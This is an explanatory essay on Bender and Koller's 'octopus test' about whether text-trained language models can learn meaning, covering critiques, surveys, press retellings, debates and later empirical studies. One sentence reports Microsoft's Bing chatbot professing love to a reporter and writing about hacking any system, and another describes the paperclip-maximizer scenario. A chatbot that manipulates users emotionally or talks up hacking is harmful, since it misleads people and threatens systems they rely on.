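# The octopus argument in public debates over AI hype and AI risk

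## What the octopus test says

The octopus test is a thought experiment about whether a computer system trained only on text can learn what the text means. The computational linguists Emily M. Bender, of the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, of Saarland University, published it in a research paper in July 2020. In the story, an octopus taps a telegraph cable and learns to imitate the messages that pass along it, but he cannot give real help when someone needs it. The story reached a much larger public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, notably through Elizabeth Weil's 2023 magazine profile of Bender. People now cite it in arguments about whether chatbots understand anything and how dangerous AI might become.

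The paper grew out of a quarrel on Twitter. In an oral history that Quanta Magazine published in 2025, Bender recalled "unending arguments" with people who insisted that language models really do understand. One was about using BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to fill in the blacked-out passages of the Mueller report, which Bender thought was a terrible idea. Koller suggested writing the argument up as peer-reviewed research to settle the matter, but Bender said the paper "did not put an end to it."

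*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), whose title refers to natural language understanding, opens by criticizing hype about language models. BERT's developers had written of training a model that "understands sentence relationships", and Google had advertised BERT's ability to understand the intent behind a search. Bender and Koller called such statements gross overclaims if meant literally, and said that loose wording among researchers feeds hype in the press. In their main argument, they go further and claim that the way language models learn prevents them from learning meaning at all.

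### Form, meaning and understanding

Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings of text, such as the next word in a sentence or a missing one. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things that speakers want to convey or get done. M is a set of pairs (e, i), each matching an expression with an intent that it can evoke. They define understanding as working out the intent i from the expression e.

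Suppose a guest says "It's cold in here" to a host sitting beside an open window. The expression is those four words, and the intent is to have the window shut. On Bender and Koller's account, the host works out the intent in two steps. The host first understands the words' standing meaning, roughly that the temperature in this place is low, which is the same whoever says them. The host then infers the request from the open window and a guess about what the guest wants. Someone inspecting a wine cellar might say the same words as praise.

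A language model's training data is a very long list of expressions without the intents behind them. Bender and Koller hold that no amount of studying the expressions will recover the intents. They extend this to standing meanings, which also have to connect with a world outside the text. Their critics mostly attack the claim that what is missing can't be recovered, because the expressions may contain traces of it.

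### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and write to each other over an underwater telegraph cable left by earlier visitors. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he can predict B's replies with great accuracy. He also notices which words appear in similar contexts. But he could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, because he has never encountered the word together with the object. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

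For a while A notices nothing. She and B mostly exchange small talk, which the octopus can manage because a reply only has to fit what came before.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks how B's attempt went. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but these words have appeared in similar contexts to "mango" and "nail". B used to reply "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about mangos and nails, so the octopus sends that. A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller argue that if she is, it is because she alone gave the reply its meaning. People who send English sentences usually mean something by them, so she assumes that this sender does too.

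Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for a way to turn them into a weapon. Stock replies no longer work, so the octopus would give himself away, but the bear eats A before she notices the deception.

The bear episode is not a clean test of meaning. Good advice would also take reasoning and invention, as Bender and Koller acknowledge, so a bad answer might come from a lack of either. They therefore add two narrower cases. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program run, and must then execute a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call both tests "ridiculous". Nobody could expect the model to pass, because its training never showed it what code does when run or which words go with which pictures.

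### Two claims

The paper makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The learning claim is that a system trained on form alone "has a priori no way to learn meaning". The performance claim is that such a system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" because it cannot connect its utterances to the world.

Bender and Koller infer the performance claim from the learning claim. They argue that because the octopus has no access to meaning, his messages will eventually diverge from those of someone who does. One can accept the learning claim but reject the inference. The philosopher John Searle took a similar position in 1980 with his Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules in books. Searle granted that the answers might be perfect but denied that there was any understanding. Bender and Koller claim more than Searle did, because they do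 not grant that a system that has learned only from form could answer perfectly. The performance of such a system could therefore be evidence against their position, but not against his.

It is hard to say how much evidence, or what kind, is needed to judge the performance claim. Bender and Koller don't say how long or difficult a "sufficiently sensitive" test must be, so a model that has passed a hundred tests might still fail the next. Passes can make the claim less plausible but can't refute it. The two authors also seem to have emphasized different things. In the conference's online chat, excerpted in Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), Koller said that unrestricted communication would eventually expose a learner that had seen only form. Bender wrote that the point "isn't really whether O could fool A" but what is missing from the octopus's input.

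Bender and Koller also cite how children learn to support their claim that meaning can't be learned from form alone. Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not pick up German from it, and infants learn Mandarin sounds from a person who interacts with them but not from recordings. This support is weaker than it looks, because television supplies pictures along with speech, so the Dutch children had more than form and still did not learn German. The finding suggests that children need interaction, but we can infer little from it about what a very different kind of learner could extract from text.

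### The trials with GPT-2

In December 2019 Bender and Koller tested GPT-2, then a well-known language model from OpenAI, on the octopus's problem. They typed in A's cry for help, and GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a more helpful prompt, in which a man called Robinson describes the bear and the sticks and a survivalist begins to give advice. They printed the first five continuations. In one, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Another had Robinson hold the sticks over his head until his heart stopped. A third included "#YouCanDoIt" and turned into a news item about a grizzly.

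Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". Its five continuations gave seven, six, ten, five and, in one case, no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

That remark is the performance claim in its most easily refuted form, since it names a task and covers every model of the kind. It was refuted within months. By the time Michael wrote his post in 2020, the blogger Gwern Branwen had already got correct arithmetic out of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. GPT-2's failures also show less than Bender and Koller concluded from them. They blamed its ignorance of meaning, but Michael pointed out that GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages, and that a web page which opens with a man, a bear and some sticks may well go on as a joke. Unlike the octopus, who had trained on the job he had to do, imitating B, GPT-2 was tested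 on a job it hadn't trained for, so a silly continuation might show only that nobody had found the right way to ask.

### What the authors leave open

The argument applies only to systems trained on form alone, a narrower class than its later fame suggests. Bender and Koller accept that if the data also include photographs, or records of whether a conversation achieved its purpose, a system could conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intended. They say the same of reading-comprehension exercises in which people have marked how pieces of text relate in meaning. They even allow that BERT has probably learned "something about meaning", a useful but incomplete reflection of it.

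The most awkward concession is about Java. GitHub is full of unit tests, short checks that state what a piece of code should return for a given input, so a model trained on all of GitHub sees some inputs paired with outputs. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these pairs, provided its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret unit tests. They call this "partial grounding", where grounding means a link between language and what it is about.

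Some systems learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without paired translations. Bender and Koller write that if these systems ever matched those trained on paired translations, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. They answer that accurate translation would then turn out not to require understanding. This is consistent, but it protects their conclusion by giving up translation as a test of it, and a defender could give the same answer for any task that a model masters.

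### Michael's objection

Michael, then a doctoral student at Bender's own university, wrote the most searching of the early replies, in which he asks how much meaning is absent from text. Suppose the octopus has worked out from the messages where every colour word falls on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and vivid to washed out, without knowing what the scales represent. He then climbs ashore, and A shows him something light, something dark, something warm and so on. He can immediately use "lavender" correctly, though nobody has shown him lavender. Michael thinks the octopus must have learned the word partly underwater. Bender had conceded something close to this in the conference chat, where she wrote that a small "toe hold" plus the structure in language could in principle get a learner "a long ways". The text may already contain that toehold. When a model has to predict what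 follows `assertEquals(f(x),` in a file of code, the next item is usually the value of f(x), so predicting well amounts to running the program, and no developer has to point out the unit tests to the model. If that is right, the claim that a system can't learn meaning from text alone weakens to the claim that it can't learn quite all of it, and it is no longer obvious that the octopus must fail.

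In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized the point about unit tests. They imagined a learner that can ask, as often as it likes, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. If each expression keeps the same value wherever it appears, as in plain arithmetic, the learner can succeed by going through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds the first that equals the target, then using that string's position in the list to represent the value. If an expression's value can change with context, as a variable's can in ordinary code, no finite number of questions is enough for some languages. This gives Bender and Koller some support, but for a demanding standard that requires the learner to get every case exactly right. A system that grasped most of a language would fail this standard,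 and so would most people. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claim about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code.

Michael later told Quanta Magazine that his post was a "takedown" in a friendly tone, but it ends by mostly agreeing with Bender and Koller about wording. He wrote that people who loosely say a model "understands language" are tacitly making assumptions about truth and belief that nobody had shown to hold.

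### A divided field

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which Bender wrote with the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and others. They start from the octopus paper's premise that language models train on form and have no access to meaning, and examine the harm that follows when people read meaning into the output. They use "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning", so the term summarizes the conclusion of the octopus argument.

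Researchers disagreed about both papers. In May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people working in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds such systems, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. They reported answers from 327 researchers, each with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. The proposition closest to the learning claim was that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. Agreement rose to 67% when the model could also have images or other sensory data.

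Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should, so some of the disagreement may be about what the word means. The sample covered about 5% of eligible researchers and overrepresented Americans, with 58% of respondents in the United States, compared with 35% of the field's professional association. American respondents agreed far more often than Europeans (61% to 31%), so a more representative sample might have shown less than half agreeing.

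Only 36% of respondents thought that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands. Some respondents apparently believed that a model could learn to understand from text but that no written test would prove it had. They would reject the claim that a model cannot learn to understand from text, but would not accept good answers as evidence against that claim.

In the same survey, 36% of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Several respondents objected that nuclear war set the bar too high, and others that software does not make decisions. At least when groups are compared, doubt that models can understand language did not go with less concern about catastrophe. Among women, 37% thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 58% of men, yet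 46% of women found such a catastrophe plausible, compared with 36% of all respondents.

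## How New York Magazine retold the story in 2023

Within three months of ChatGPT's release, Microsoft had added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and, when he asked about its dark side, wrote about hacking any system on the internet. New York Magazine published *You Are Not a Parrot*, a profile of Bender, soon afterwards, on 1 March 2023. Weil (2023) presents Bender as someone who had warned people in time. Weil lists the recent embarrassments, notes that the octopus paper came before all of them, and tells the octopus story before turning to Bender's life and career. She writes of the paper, "The big question underlying it is not about tech. It's about us." She wants readers to conclude that chatbots are not people, and that blurring the difference is dangerous.

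Bender had a large audience by then. She told Quanta Magazine that she counted five workdays without media contact between January and June, out of roughly 125. That count includes requests of every kind, and most of them probably weren't about the octopus argument.

### What Weil changed

Weil takes the set-up almost word for word from the paper. Her version departs from it once the octopus begins to reply.

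| | Bender and Koller | Weil |
|---|---|---|
| The octopus joins in | He is lonely, cuts the cable and answers in B's place | He "enters the conversation", with no motive and no cut cable |
| The catapult | A invents it; the octopus sends back empty praise, which may satisfy her | It is the advice that a competent friend would have sent against the bear |
| The bear | It eats A before she notices the deception | A "feels duped" and the octopus is "exposed as a fraud" |
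| Why he fails | He can't connect words with things, and the task also takes reasoning and creative thinking | He has "no referents" |

Some of these omissions are ordinary compression, but leaving out the catapult scene weakens the retelling, because the octopus's deception succeeds there. Bender and Koller used the scene to show how readily people find sense in text, which is also Weil's main theme. Bender told her that people have built machines that can "mindlessly generate text" but have not learned to "stop imagining the mind behind it". The scene is the part of the paper that best supports Weil, but she says only that the ruse "works for a while".

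Weil's explanation of the octopus's failure is also narrower than the paper's. Bender and Koller define meaning by what a speaker intends to communicate, while Weil defines it by referents, the things words refer to. A robot with a camera could learn which objects are coconuts without learning what A wants when she mentions one.

The profile also leaves out the limits of the paper's argument. The paper covers systems trained only to predict text, and it allows that such systems could become "important components" of one that does understand. Weil applies the story to the technology behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained further using people's ratings of its answers. Readers of the profile would not know to ask whether those ratings supply any of what the octopus lacked, which is a fair question.

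### From meaning to facts, bullshit and dignity

Weil next writes that language models are "great at mimicry and bad at facts" because they lack "real-world, embodied referents". The paper gives this only weak support. Bender and Koller warn against confusing what a speaker means with what is true, since speakers can be mistaken or lie. A person can understand a false rumour and pass it on, and a machine that copied a good encyclopedia would produce mostly true sentences without understanding them. Training on text alone doesn't guarantee truth, but how often a model gets facts wrong depends on its texts and training, which the octopus story doesn't address. "Embodied" is Weil's addition. Bender and Koller thought that photographs might supply part of what text lacks, and a system can train on photographs without having a body.

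She then calls language models the ideal of the bullshitter in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true, only whether it persuades. The comparison partly fits, because a system with no access to the world can't check its sentences against it and is in a sense indifferent to truth. But a bullshitter wants to persuade, and on Bender's view a language model doesn't want anything. The comparison suits the octopus better than the software, because he is lonely and deliberately poses as B.

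The article moves furthest from the octopus argument when it turns to human dignity. Weil describes a 2022 lecture in Toronto in which Bender argued against the idea that the brain is a computer and the computer a brain. A man in the audience asked why membership of the human species should matter for moral respect, and Bender answered that people deserve it "by virtue of being human". She also told Weil that she won't converse with anyone who refuses to posit her humanity "as an axiom". Her principle is indeed a moral axiom, so nothing about how language models learn could support or undermine it, and people would deserve no less respect if a model did learn meaning.

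The worry about lifelike chatbots also doesn't depend on the octopus. Weil had tea with Blake Lemoine, whom Google fired in 2022 after he claimed that its language model LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine feared that people would get used to treating things that seem like people as if they were not. Weil replies that this is Bender's point. Lemoine and Bender disagree completely about whether the machine has a mind, but both are alarmed that users can't tell. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who told Weil that companies should be liable for making "counterfeit people", was also objecting to how convincing the imitation is.

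### Manning's reply

Christopher Manning, a computational linguist who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, gives the main opposing view in the profile. Weil writes that he thinks language need not refer to anything outside itself, but his own words are milder. He called the view that meaning requires referents "a narrow position", though not "completely invalid", and asked for a broader one. Weil also quotes him defining a word's meaning as "a description of the contexts in which it appears", an approach called distributional semantics. She says that Manning proposed the term, but Bender and Koller's 2020 paper already had a section on it.

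By Manning's definition, the octopus knows quite a lot about the word "coconut", because he has seen it used in the same contexts as "mango". Weil infers that, for anyone who accepts this definition, language models "are not the octopus". That doesn't follow, because they could be exactly like the octopus, who would now count as having learned some meaning even though he still couldn't pick out a coconut. The definition changes only what we call his knowledge. Bender and Koller's definition has a similar weakness, since it places meaning partly outside language from the start. We can't tell from either definition how much a learner could work out about the world from the contexts of words, which is what Michael had asked in 2020.

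Bender and Koller answered the contexts view. They wrote that the slogan "meaning is use" refers to how people use language in the world, not to how a word is distributed in texts. Distributions can also mislead. For example, people rarely write "four-legged dog", because everyone knows how many legs dogs have. This is a good reason to expect gaps in what models can learn from text, but it doesn't show that they can learn nothing about the world from it.

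Manning offered Weil little evidence for his side. He admitted that his case "isn't a very formal argument" and said of the models' importance that "it just hits you." Bender and Koller use the catapult scene to warn against trusting this kind of impression. In *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, Manning (2022) had described models such as GPT-3 as a "universal language understanding and generation base", wording that Bender and Koller would have counted as hype.

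Weil says that linguists and philosophers agreed with Bender until recently, but researchers were arguing both sides before the profile appeared. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) supports Bender and argues that word meanings must also have a basis in perception and action. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill argue against critics who think a model's training data or objective rules out meaning, and they make a case close to Manning's.

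Weil also points out that Manning is a partner in a venture fund that invests in AI, while Bender has no financial stake. That may be relevant to their disagreement over how fast companies should release products, but not to whether the contexts in which a word appears amount to its meaning.

### Altman's tweet and Downes's objection

On 4 December 2022, four days after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." Bender told Weil that this kind of comparison comes up "ridiculously frequently". In her view, people want so badly to believe that language models are intelligent that they lower their estimate of themselves to match the models.

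She may be right about the motive, but this doesn't show that Altman was wrong. A better answer, found in the octopus paper, is that even if A and B choose their words by some statistical process in the brain, they have also seen coconuts and have things they want to tell each other. Altman's joke doesn't remove that difference between them and the octopus. It works against the phrase "stochastic parrot" because the phrase draws attention to probability, and brains may well run on probability too.

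The Canadian blogger Stephen Downes, who was disappointed by the profile, made the joke into an argument. He wrote that the octopus and the parrot "beg the very question they purport to prove". He argued that if human thought takes place in a neural network, then it is also "essentially stochastic", and there is no magical place in the head that holds meanings.

This is a fair objection to the parrot, but the octopus is harder to dismiss. He has a brain, and Bender and Koller let him be as clever as anyone likes. They restrict only the information that reaches him. Downes's charge of circularity does fit Weil's wording, because she explains the octopus's failure by saying he has "no idea what bears or sticks are", which is what the story was meant to establish. The charge also partly fits the paper, which calls reconstructing intentions from text alone "hopeless" and illustrates that claim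 without proving it.

### Podcasts, blogs and lectures

Bender had already told the whole story publicly in September 2021, before ChatGPT existed, on *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*, an episode of the podcast Gradient Dissent. The host, Lukas Biewald, had taken her introductory linguistics course at Stanford. She said the octopus was originally a dolphin, and that she and Koller switched because octopuses are more entertaining and live in surroundings less like ours. She also said that things like images, other sensors and the ability to ask people questions might take a machine much further than text alone. She said understanding was not impossible for machines, but that "language modeling is not natural language understanding."

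Biewald was not convinced, and asked why the octopus couldn't work out what a catapult does. He had learned mathematics largely through words, and had marked the work of students who were blind from birth and yet seemed to visualize the problems. Bender agreed that people use words to learn about things they have never encountered, but said they can do this because they already have a language, whereas the octopus "never got that initial grounding".

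After the profile appeared, a commenter raised the same objection on *Linguist vs. Chatbots*, a post on the blog Language Hat that praised Weil's article. The commenter pointed out that most people know about bear attacks only from hearsay, so the right advice could well have passed along the cable. The commenter hadn't read the paper and thought the magazine might have garbled it. Weil had in fact left out the part about acquiring a first language, which Bender's answer depends on. Michael's objection that the text may already contain a toehold still applies to that answer.

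Other writers copied Weil's version and drew new lessons from it. Jason Kottke quoted it at length on his blog, in *The Octopus Test for Large Language Model AIs*, as a warning against treating chatbots as people: "Bing isn't in love with anyone". He compared chatbots to his partly self-driving car, which handles routine driving very well but does something stupid when it has to make a hard decision. He admitted the analogy was inexact. A car with sensors has much more than text to go on, so his lesson is about trusting machines in emergencies and has little to do with meaning.

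On 23 March 2023, Gordon Swobe posted the story to a transhumanist mailing list in a message titled *Bender's Octopus*, inserting "[ChatGPT]" after "octopus". He used it to argue that language models are not conscious because they "lack referents". The original paper does not make this claim, and the story supports it poorly because the octopus feels lonely despite lacking referents.

Bender herself presented the catapult and the bear on separate slides in November 2023, in the lecture *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* (Bender, 2023) at a children's hospital in Toronto. She argued there that synthetic text has almost no appropriate use in medicine. The octopus's useless replies about the bear came from GPT-2, although ChatGPT was by then almost a year old. Her stronger points did not depend on the octopus. She cited a 2023 study that put nine questions, five times each, to ChatGPT, Bing, Bard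 and Claude and found debunked race-based medicine in answers from all four. She also asked whether busy doctors would have time to check what a model wrote.

In the lecture, Bender also presented a newer thought experiment, an early version of which she had tried on Biewald. You are alone in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and Thai food, but someone has removed every document that contains pictures or any other language. Could you learn Thai? Bender answered that only strategies that bring in outside information work, such as finding the translation of a book you know well. Most readers will probably feel that they couldn't do it, which makes this thought experiment more vivid than the octopus. But that feeling is weak evidence about a system that can compare billions of sentences.

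Vox's podcast Unexplainable told the octopus story in March 2025, in the second episode of a series called "Good Robot". Bender complains in *Media*, a list of her press appearances, that the host presented the story as about "an AI" and as similar to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a powerful AI told to make paperclips turns everything into them. The first complaint seems a little harsh, since she and Koller had themselves compared the octopus to a chatbot. The second is well founded. The paperclip AI is dangerous because it is so good at getting things done, whereas the octopus fails at the one job that matters. Both are extremely intelligent, but Bender and Koller made the octopus intelligent only to rule out stupidity as the reason it fails.

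A few months later the linguist Johann-Mattis List told an even shorter version in a public lecture series in Germany. In the University of Passau's account, *Machines with a pinch of common sense?*, the story has no catapult or even sticks, and the octopus fails because he "has no knowledge of bears". List used the story alongside Searle's Chinese Room to argue that language models are con artists, and added that ability and understanding are different things. Searle's story shows ability without understanding, but the octopus is an odd example of it because he can't do the job.

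List's colleague Christian Bentz disagreed with him. Bentz said that a robot that passes the salt when asked has understood the request, because it has worked out what the speaker wanted. His example is weaker evidence against Bender's view than it looks, because the robot has to connect words with an actual salt cellar. Bender had told Biewald in 2021 that when a voice assistant sets a timer as asked, "to a certain extent, it has understood."

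## Do newer models refute the octopus argument?

On 25 March 2025, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. Bubeck was the lead author of "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", an influential 2023 paper on large language models. The moderator, Eliza Strickland of the magazine IEEE Spectrum, asked whether these models really understand or are "just mimicking training data".

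According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender made essentially the same argument as the octopus paper, that the models train only on form and people supply the meaning. She also put the burden of proof on her opponent, arguing that it is an extraordinary claim to say a language model understands, and that nobody can verify it while the training data are hidden. Until the data are released, a good answer may show only how closely the system models them.

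Bubeck answered that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder". He described how quickly models had moved from high-school mathematics to problems that no human can solve alone, but he didn't think that benchmarks, the field's standard tests, show understanding. He thought people have to judge that by questioning a system and seeing how deep it can go. Bender distrusted benchmarks too, because there is always a "whole wide world" outside what they cover.

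In an online discussion titled *The Great Chatbot Debate* (2025), one viewer complained that Bubeck relied on questions he had tried himself and was fairly sure were not in the training set. This is only an anonymous paraphrase, but anyone who argues from a company's private model faces the same problem.

The Computer History Museum promised in its announcement, *The Great Chatbot Debate* (2025), that the audience would vote on the winner. The museum's account of the evening gives no result and does not mention the octopus.

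### The paper's own tests

The octopus paper is easier to check than either speaker's position because Bender and Koller named specific tasks in it. They wrote that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond GPT-2 and any other pure language model. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-3, in June 2020. It gives the clearest test of that prediction because it was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2 and was still trained only on text.

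Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave GPT-3 some solved sums in the prompt and then asked it new ones. It got all the two-digit additions right and 80% of the three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of the four-digit ones. When they searched the training data for the three-digit addition problems, they found fewer than 1% of them, so GPT-3 had not simply memorized the answers. Many of its mistakes came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

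Some researchers had expected GPT-3 to fail. The linguist Christopher Potts told Quanta Magazine that he set it logic questions to show colleagues that it was "a party trick", but after several attempts had to admit that it was much more. The computer scientist Yejin Choi recalled that GPT-2's commonsense knowledge had been close to useless, while GPT-3's was "about two-thirds good". Choi also gave sceptics evidence in late 2023, when she showed that the latest GPT models, which seemed good at multiplication, became very bad at it with three- or four-digit numbers. Someone who understands long multiplication can apply the same method to longer numbers, though many people would also make mistakes without paper. Her result is a good reason to doubt that those models had learned the general method, but it doesn't make the prediction about three plus five correct.

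The bear prompt has also become a poor test because Bender and Koller published it in 2020 and people have argued about it online ever since. A model trained on recent web text may well have seen the question along with suggested answers, so sensible advice from it would be weak evidence against the octopus argument.

An unsolved mathematical problem avoids this difficulty because nobody has written the answer down. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimization, reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof, had verified it. The system could have learned its methods from existing mathematics, as human mathematicians do, but it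 could not have copied the proof. Bender's suggestion that good answers only reflect the training data is therefore much harder to apply to this proof than to a chatbot's exam results.

### Which systems count as language models?

A defender of the octopus argument can reply that the system behind such a proof is not a language model in the paper's narrow sense. This may well be true, but then the argument does not apply to that system.

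If today's systems count as trained on form alone, the performance claim has failed on arithmetic, the clearest task that Bender and Koller set, and what remains of it is a prediction that models will eventually fail some harder test. If images, human feedback and tools take today's systems outside the definition, the octopus no longer describes them, and nobody can use it to show that a current chatbot doesn't understand. Critics can't reasonably apply the argument to ChatGPT when it says something foolish and then exclude ChatGPT from the definition when it does well.

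The answer depends partly on how much the extra training changes. People's ratings of ChatGPT's answers are a crude form of the conversation records that Bender and Koller thought might help a system learn meaning. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) thinks that training on such ratings makes little difference to a model's knowledge of meaning, because it controls the model's output without significantly altering its internal representation of language. He points out that earlier GPT models showed similar abilities without it. If he is right, chatbots are still much like the octopus, and their successes count against the performance claim. He notes that the philosophers Mollo and Millière take the opposite view.

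The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio is more sympathetic to Bender. His essay *🎯🦜* (Salvaggio, 2026) goes through the stochastic parrots passage line by line. He has the most trouble with its claim that a language model's text is not based on any model of the reader's state of mind, because a whole industry adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader. He says human feedback ties the model to a person outside it.

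Salvaggio is less impressed by tools. He writes that a chatbot that can look up a timetable is more useful to someone with a train to catch, but that not much has changed at the level of meaning, because the model receives the train's status as more text. This seems right about a simple lookup. The octopus also received text that depended on real events, since an actual bear caused A's cry for help.

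The octopus had no way to check his guesses about what the messages meant. In her 2023 lecture slides, Bender wrote that learning meaning requires access to the outside world, so that a learner can form and test hypotheses about what speakers intend. A system that trains on the results of running its own programs can do something similar, at least for what the programs do, and so can one that trains with a proof checker. Bender and Koller had already conceded that unit tests might give a learner "partial grounding" in Java, and running the code provides far more of the same kind of evidence. The octopus is therefore probably a worse model of systems trained in this way than of GPT-3, although a system can't learn from a compiler or a proof checker what A wants when she writes to B.

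None of this settles the learning claim. If a model trained only on text gives excellent answers, a defender can say, as Searle did, that such answers don't amount to understanding. That reply is consistent, but it means giving up the story's ending, in which the octopus can't help A. If the model also has images and tools, it may have learned meaning from them, as Bender and Koller thought possible. Making progress requires asking what a model can get from the text itself.

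### The invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish following the meaning of an instruction from repeating familiar patterns. They described strange invented languages to language models and asked the models to write in those languages, without giving examples of correct output. They were arguing against a "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", which holds that surface patterns, such as which words or symbols tend to occur together, can explain everything a model does.

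They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without a stage of written-out reasoning, and collected 50 outputs for each rule. One group of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English. In the baseline task, the models wrote an English story. In the second, the prompt listed the rare pairs but still asked for ordinary English. In the third, the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely repeat what they have just seen, the two prompts containing the list should have had similar effects.

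GPT-4o's stories changed sharply when the prompt told it to use the rare letter pairs as a language instead of only listing them. In its typical story, these pairs rose from 0.2% to 57% of all letter pairs. OLMo and the reasoning version of Qwen showed the same large difference once the researchers had removed surrounding English from the outputs. Llama's figure was only 0.04% even when the prompt told it to use the new language, and the researchers could not reliably distinguish these outputs from those it wrote after only seeing the list.

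A second group of tasks asked models to add an irrelevant verb after each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When also told that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning, every model produced less similar verb pairs. Related words usually appear near each other in English, so the models had to go against a strong pattern in the language.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented systems. In one, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first system and the future in the second, and about 15 such rules applied at once. All the models came closer to the answer key than random strings did, but that is a weak test. A harder version used mainly numbers and punctuation, and its correct answer shared no characters with the prompt, so copying could not help. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo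 and Llama. Qwen with reasoning also matched some answer keys exactly.

To check for memorization, Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training collections, including OLMo's, for 19 revealing phrases from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts. This partly provides the open evidence that Bender asked for in the debate, though they couldn't search GPT-4o's private training data.

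The results are strong evidence against the idea that these models only recombine surface patterns, but weaker evidence against the octopus argument, because Llama, the only model close to a pure text predictor, did worst. The others had further training, which may partly explain their success, although the study was not designed to compare kinds of training. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that statistical learning produces the abstractions and that later training helps bring them out, which would fit Schüle's view.

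Their "meaning" also differs from Bender and Koller's. A model must use the content of an instruction to follow a rule about verb endings, but it needn't connect any word with a thing outside language. The story doesn't limit the octopus to shallow patterns, so he might master an invented grammar and still fail to recognise a coconut.

### Matching words with pictures

The second line of evidence concerns that coconut. AI systems represent each word or image as a list of numbers called an embedding, and they give similar lists to items they treat as similar. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review evidence that text and image embeddings have much the same internal structure even when developers train the systems separately. They quote Søgaard's explanation that words used together tend to refer to things that occur together in our experience. For example,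 people describing a hike mention mountains, trails and camping, which also occur together on hikes.

If the two structures are similar enough, a computer can line them up without being given any matched pairs of words and pictures. Ramidi and Scharp report that Schnaus and colleagues did this with separate language and vision models. Their best result in a small trial with ten categories was to match all ten correctly. They then built a classifier for a standard collection of photographs, also in ten categories. It classified 51% correctly without any labelled examples, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

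This comes surprisingly close to the jumping-dogs test, which Bender and Koller had called ridiculous. Schnaus and colleagues' result suggests that the structure of the texts and the photographs can reveal some of the links between them. Counting jumping dogs is far harder than sorting photographs into ten categories, and the classifier still got almost half the photographs wrong, but the task no longer looks impossible in principle.

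Ramidi and Scharp apply the idea to the octopus. If he had a camera, he could build an embedding of his own pictures and try different ways of fitting it to the islanders' words. Once he had matched enough words to pictures, he could use the word "coconut" to produce an image of one, though he had never seen one. This is a more detailed version of Michael's story about the word "lavender".

A defender can fairly say that an octopus with a camera has more than form, and that Bender and Koller always allowed for photographs. But this reply concedes a good deal, because the camera never shows him a coconut labelled with its name, so he must rely mostly on structure already in the messages to connect the word to the object. The learning claim would then be right only in the narrow sense that text alone doesn't supply the last connection to the world.

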